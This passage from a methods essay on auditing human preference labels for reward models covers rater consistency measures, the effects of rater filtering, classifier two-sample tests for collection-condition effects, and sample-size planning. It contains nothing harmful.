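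Edited pairs, such as those Bharadwaj and colleagues made, have the same limit when used alone. A developer could learn more about the cause by giving the same pairs to two models, one trained on hurried labels and the other on unhurried ones.

Comparing labels with verified answers can show which of two collection conditions produces better labels and what kind of mistakes each encourages, as it did when crowdworkers checked emissions figures for Beck and colleagues. This audit works only for questions with right answers, so it can't be used on the many preference labels that concern tone or style.

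In a cross-condition test, such as Kern and colleagues' five-by-five grid, a model may score worse on labels from another condition simply because those labels are noisier. Geva and colleagues had a similar problem when models did worse on examples from writers absent from the training data, since those writers might have produced harder examples. To check, they moved 10–30% of one writer's examples into the training set, removed the same number of other examples, and tested on that writer's remaining examples. Accuracy quickly rose by 10 to 20 points on two of three datasets, so those examples weren't inherently hard, but it barely changed on the third.

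A developer can do the same with labels from a slower condition. If adding a small number of them to the training set closes most of the gap, the model had probably learned something specific to the faster condition.

### An effect that an average can hide

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, randomly assigned people either to read chatbot answers or to hear a synthetic voice speak them. They used 100 prompts from PRISM, with two answers each. Each participant scored both answers to 20 of the prompts, one after the other, on a scale from 1 to 100. After exclusions, 94 people remained, and each answer had about nine scores from readers and about nine from listeners.

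Hearing the answers instead of reading them did not significantly change the average gap between the two answers' scores. But listeners and readers gave the higher average score to the same answer on only 53 of the 100 prompts, when 50 would be expected by chance.

The average gap can miss an effect of hearing the answers. If the numbering of the two answers is arbitrary, hearing them could help answer 1 on half the prompts and answer 2 on the other half, leaving the average unchanged. The 53% figure is also weak evidence, because two groups of nine readers might disagree about many winners too. A regression that allowed the effect of hearing to differ between prompts provides better evidence. It fitted the scores significantly better than one that assumed a single effect, and the effect varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about 13 points.

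An audit is more informative if it codes choices by a feature that the collection condition might affect, such as length. Longer answers got higher scores from both readers and listeners, but length raised readers' scores about 40% more. Broukhim and colleagues suggest this is because listeners can't skim or see at a glance how long an answer is. The evidence for the difference is fairly weak (p = 0.045), but it points to something a reward model could learn.

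### Do raters give the same answer twice?

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four measures of consistency. Temporal consistency compares a rater's judgments of the same item at different times. Framing consistency compares judgments of items that mean the same but have different wording, and order consistency compares judgments of the same two answers in opposite orders. For each of these, the score is the share of n items on which the rater's two responses match. On a 100-point scale, the researchers suggest counting responses as a match if they are within a limit such as 15 points:

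consistency of rater a = (1/n) × Σ_x 1[ |r_a(x, c₁) − r_a(x, c₂)| ≤ 15 ]

Here r_a(x, c) is the rater's score for item x in version c, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The fourth measure, cross-item consistency, is the correlation between a rater's judgments of different items about the same value.

Some studies combine these checks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. No repeated rating differed from the original by more than one point. A large change could have come from either the passage of time or the new order, but the stability of the ratings suggests that neither had much effect. The study also included pairs of identical responses to catch inattentive annotators.

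Ghafouri and colleagues tested temporal consistency on PRISM, whose raters scored answers in their own conversations. They looked for near-identical exchanges that one rater had scored at least 15 points apart, and report 136 cases among 683 candidate pairs (20%). This rate is hard to interpret, partly because a table in the appendix uses the same similarity threshold but lists 24,138 cases among 43,933 pairs (55%). Also, the chatbot's two answers differed in about half of the 136 cases, so the rater may have had a good reason to score them differently.

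The researchers then narrowed the 136 cases to 44 in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the rater had no real preference. In 14, the rater seemed to have constructed a preference on the spot, for example when a neutral reply about Kanye West could seem either balanced or evasive. The researchers attributed four cases to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled view.

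The researchers based these categories on their own reading of each exchange. They selected only cases with large differences, so the 44 cases can't show how common each type is among all labels. Some changes may have reasons that the text doesn't show, since the same greeting can come at different points in a conversation.

To test framing consistency, Ghafouri and colleagues used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). They found seven pairs of similar prompts and considered three of the pairs equivalent. When one person rated two equivalent prompts, the scores were more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. The rate was 5% for questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for requests to manipulate a nuclear reactor. One rater gave the two reactor prompts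 scores of 100 and 0.

A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. Others could disagree about the reactor pair, because one prompt involves ignoring alarms and the other involves suppressing automatic shutdown.

The overall rate of inconsistency on PluriHarms is also too high. Ghafouri and colleagues report that 240 of 673 pairs of ratings (36%) were at least 15 points apart, but this count includes ratings of the four pairs of prompts that differed in substance. In about 106 of the 240 cases, the rater gave the higher score to the prompt that the researchers considered more harmful.

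Both analyses provide good evidence that some raters give very different scores to the same or similar content, but little evidence about collection effects, because neither dataset varied the screen, the instructions or the pace of work.

### Removing the inconsistent raters

PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure to compare raters across the whole dataset. They had three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and kept only the themes on which all three agreed. For each rater and theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

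inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance for random sets of the rater's scores

A ratio well below 1 is taken as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. Raters with ratios below the median gave prompts harm scores that averaged 13.2 points higher than the other raters' scores. Across raters, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65.

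The more consistent half of the raters gave a mean rating 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half. The paper's abstract presents this gap as the shift in mean ratings caused by removing inconsistent raters, but removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

The abstract also reports that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking a majority vote, with scores above 50 counting as harmful. Panels drawn from the more consistent half of raters gave a different label from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% figure seems to be the sum of these two percentages, but only the first measures the effect of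 removing the less consistent raters.

Even this smaller figure needs a baseline, because removing half of the raters at random would also change some verdicts. It could change many, since Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline prompts. They aimed to take 64% of the prompts from the middle three of 11 levels of harm.

A high ratio can also reflect careful judgment. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from benign to clearly harmful, and chose the final 150 from these. People's ratings generally rose with the intended level of harm, so prompts on the same theme can differ a lot in how harmful they are. The table shows how two invented raters score five prompts on each of two themes, ordered from mildest to worst.

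| | Fraud | Self-harm | Average | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater X | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | About 1 |
| Rater Y | 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 65 | 0 |

X distinguishes mild requests from serious ones, while Y reacts only to the topic. The ratio makes Y look perfectly consistent and X look no better than random. If many real raters gave uniformly high scores to alarming topics, that could also explain part of the 13.2-point gap. Ghafouri and colleagues' data can't rule this out without a measure of how well each rater's scores follow the prompts' actual severity.

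Removing raters also changes whose judgments the data represents. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones. Ghafouri and colleagues found almost no link between such traits and the inconsistency ratio, so filtering might barely change the demographic mix. But it would remove many of the raters who consider borderline requests acceptable. A model trained on the remaining labels would probably become stricter, and the developer would need other evidence that the removed ratings were mistakes.

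Inconsistent choices can also reflect a weak but real preference. Someone who independently chooses A 60% of the time on each occasion repeats a choice hardly more often than someone guessing at random. With enough labels, a reward model could still learn the 60–40 preference, but a filter based on repeated choices would remove it.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on pairs where participants had a strong preference, because participants repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones. This made the test labels more reliable, but the test doesn't measure how models handle close calls, where collection conditions probably matter most.

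Finally, consistency checks can miss an effect that misleads a rater the same way each time. If compar:IA showed someone the same finished answer all at once on two different days, that person might well vote against it both times. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their measures, since a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" would pass every consistency check.

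Showing raters the same items twice can detect a collection effect if the developer changes the condition for some items and keeps it the same for others as a comparison. Suppose raters choose the longer answer 7 percentage points more often the second time when the deadline is tighter, and 2 points more often when it is unchanged. The tighter deadline then accounts for about 5 points of the increase.

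Ordinary repeats are still worth including because they are cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. For 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They suggest at least 15–20 repeats per rater, which is enough to identify most people who guess but too few to rank the others. With 20 repeats, a rater who would make the same choice 80% of the time in the long run typically scores between 71% and 89%.

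Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters, or giving their labels less weight, makes reward models better.

### Predicting the condition from the label

Consistency checks and feature regressions require a developer to decide in advance what to look for. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) analyses a more general method, in which a classifier tries to tell two sets of data apart. If both sets come from the same distribution, the classifier's accuracy on new examples should be close to 50%. This method could be adapted to preference labels.

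1. Take equal numbers of labels from two conditions, ideally for the same pairs of answers.
2. Divide them into a training set and a test set, with no rater and no pair of answers in both.
3. Train one classifier to predict the condition from the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice.
4. Train a second classifier on the same data without the choice.
5. Compare how well the two predict the condition on the test set.
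6. Shuffle the conditions among the raters at random, repeat the training and testing many times, and count how often the first classifier's advantage is as large as in the real data.

The last step replaces the simpler calculation in Lopez-Paz and Oquab's paper, which treats test examples as independent. If they were, chance would typically move the accuracy by 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 test labels. But labels from one rater tend to be alike, so a few raters with unusual tastes could move the accuracy further.

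Accuracy only slightly above 50% can be a sign of an important effect. If a share p₁ of raters choose answer A under one condition and p₂ under the other, the best possible accuracy for that pair is

½ + |p₁ − p₂| / 2

In the invented example, hurried and unhurried raters differ by 40 points on half of the pairs and don't differ on the rest. The classifier's best accuracy is therefore 70% on the first half and 50% on the second, or 60% overall. A shift of 5 points on every pair would give only 52.5%, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 2,500 independent test labels. A direct comparison of the two shares would need roughly as many labels, but the classifier also needs training data. In return, the classifier may find an effect on a feature that nobody had thought to measure.

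If a classifier can't tell with more than 50% accuracy which of two conditions a label came from, that is weak evidence that the conditions gave the same labels. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) gives examples in which a classifier failed to distinguish two different distributions because it had too few samples or used the wrong network.

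### Why the classifier can succeed for the wrong reason

Suppose that coding questions make up 80% of the hurried labels but only 20% of the unhurried ones, and all the other questions are medical. A classifier that predicts "hurried" for every coding question and "unhurried" for every medical one is right 80% of the time, even if hurry never changed a choice. Its accuracy comes only from how the company routed the work. The second classifier in the procedure exposes this by reaching the same 80% without using the choices as input.

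However, comparing the two classifiers' accuracy can miss an effect of hurry. If the accurate answer to a coding question is shorter, for example, 40% of hurried raters and 80% of unhurried raters might choose it. Before the choice is taken into account, the probability that the rater was hurried is 80%. If the rater chose the accurate answer, this falls to 67%, so the classifier still predicts "hurried". The choice never changes its prediction on medical questions either. Both classifiers are therefore 80% accurate, even though hurry lowered the share of raters choosing the accurate answer by 40 percentage points on half of the pairs.

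The developer should instead compare the probabilities that the classifiers assign to the correct condition, for example with the log loss used to train reward models. If hurry affected the labels, a classifier whose input includes the choice will then do better than one whose input doesn't.

Having both groups judge the same pairs is simpler, because the items then contain no clue to the condition. One public dataset, MultiPref, is close to this design. *ResponseRank* reports that each of the dataset's 10,461 pairs has two labels from experts with a relevant graduate degree and two from ordinary crowdworkers. If a classifier could use the choices to tell which group a label came from, the reason might be the experts' knowledge, how the researchers recruited them, or any difference in how the two groups worked.

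When the two conditions have similar but not identical items, an analyst has to decide which items are comparable. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2024) proves that this always requires assumptions when items and labels are measured on continuous scales. The proof covers tests of whether labels differ between two groups after accounting for the items. If such a test keeps its false alarm rate at or below 5% in every possible case, its chance of detecting any particular real difference is also at most 5%.

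No two items are exactly alike, so any difference in labels could come from a difference in the items. An analyst can get around this by assuming, for example, that similar items get similar labels, or by weighting the labels so that both conditions have the same mix of items. Weighting works only if the analyst can estimate the mix accurately. The theorem is a good reason to be cautious about any audit claimed to correct automatically for uneven routing, although it doesn't strictly cover choices between two answers.

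Even when the items are identical, a successful classifier shows that the labels differ but not why. The hurried labels may come from another month, another country or another group of raters. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest examining the examples on which the classifier is most certain and the features it relies on. If most of those examples are pairs with a short accurate answer, the developer has a hypothesis about length. The developer can attribute the difference to the deadline only if they assigned raters to deadlines at random, as compar:IA did with streamed and stored answers.

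### How many labels and raters?

Suppose unhurried raters choose the longer answer 50% of the time, and a developer wants to know whether a tight deadline raises this to 55%. The developer has to make two decisions. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when the deadline has no effect, commonly 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, commonly 80%. In the standard formula, these choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84:

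n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

The developer needs about 1,560 labels under each deadline if the labels are independent, for instance because each comes from a different person. In practice, each rater gives many labels, and one who likes long answers will keep choosing them.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike one rater's labels are. It is 0 if two labels from the same rater are no more alike than labels from different raters, and 1 if each rater always gives the same label. The design effect is the factor by which this similarity increases the number of labels needed. With m labels per rater,

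design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 50 labels per rater and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The developer then needs about 5,400 labels (1,560 × 3.45) from 108 raters under each deadline, for a total of 10,800 labels from 216 raters.

| Labels per rater | Design effect | Labels per condition | Raters per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.45 | 2,270 | 227 |
| 50 | 3.45 | 5,400 | 108 |
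| 200 | 10.95 | 17,200 | 86 |

Asking each rater for more labels helps less and less. With a ρ of 0.05, an experiment with fewer than 78 raters per condition can't reach 80% power however many labels they give. The 0.05 is an assumption, and a developer should estimate ρ from a pilot. If ρ were 0.10, the experiment would need about 185 raters per condition with 50 labels each.

In Broukhim and colleagues' experiment, 46 listeners gave 920 judgments. With a similar number of readers and a ρ of 0.05, such an experiment would have 80% power to detect only shifts of about 9 points or more. The paper reports intraclass correlations of 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio, but those measure how much different people agree about the same answer, so they can't be used as ρ in this formula.

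The experiment becomes much smaller if each rater works under both deadlines. A rater's general taste for long answers then affects both sets of labels equally and cancels out, so each condition needs about 1,560 × (1 − 0.05) ≈ 1,480 labels. That takes 60 raters in total, each judging 25 pairs under each deadline. Half should start with the tight deadline, so that practice and fatigue affect both conditions equally.

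Using fewer raters this way works only if each rater can switch between conditions. A deadline can easily change from one pair to the next, but a rater who has just studied a checklist can't forget it, so an experiment on instructions usually needs separate groups. A deadline experiment also needs more raters if people react very differently to the deadline.

### A low-cost design

For a developer collecting 100,000 comparisons, the first step is to record the conditions of every label, including the version of the screen and instructions, the deadline, the pay, the order of the items and how each answer appeared. Most of this takes almost no extra work once the software is in place. For *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators judged 100 items from each of two datasets while the interface logged their behaviour in the background. The logging added no time to the judgments, which averaged 56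 to 57 seconds each. At that speed, 100,000 comparisons would take about 1,600 hours.

The next step is to vary one condition at random for a small share of the work. In the example above, 60 raters judge 50 pairs each, half under a different deadline. These 3,000 labels are 3% of the project, and most replace labels the developer would have bought anyway. The developer should start with the condition most likely to affect something a reward model can learn, such as length or a confident tone.

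The random trial tests whether the deadline matters, but raters could make much the same mistakes under a tight deadline and a slightly looser one. So the developer should also have raters judge a sample of pairs again with much more time, enough to look up facts and explain their choices. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, judging an item and then explaining the judgment aloud took about six minutes. At that rate, relabelling 500 pairs would take 50 hours, or about 3% of the project's labelling time.

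Other raters should judge the same 500 pairs at the normal pace, which takes another eight hours. Without this second set of judgments, the developer couldn't tell the effect of slower work from ordinary disagreement between raters. Both sets can also serve as test data for the reward model. With 500 pairs, the chance error in the model's measured accuracy is about two percentage points, so a random sample will reveal only large differences. Adding pairs in which the longer response is less accurate would make the test more sensitive, as long as the developer reports the results for those pairs separately.

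Asking labellers to explain their choices may favour reasons that are easy to put into words, so the developer should check the slow labels on factual questions against verified answers. If the slow labels differ from the original ones no more than the second set of normal labels does, slow labels probably aren't worth paying for across the whole dataset. If the extra disagreements are mostly about long answers with factual errors, the developer can pay for slow labels on pairs with such answers and keep the normal pace for the rest.
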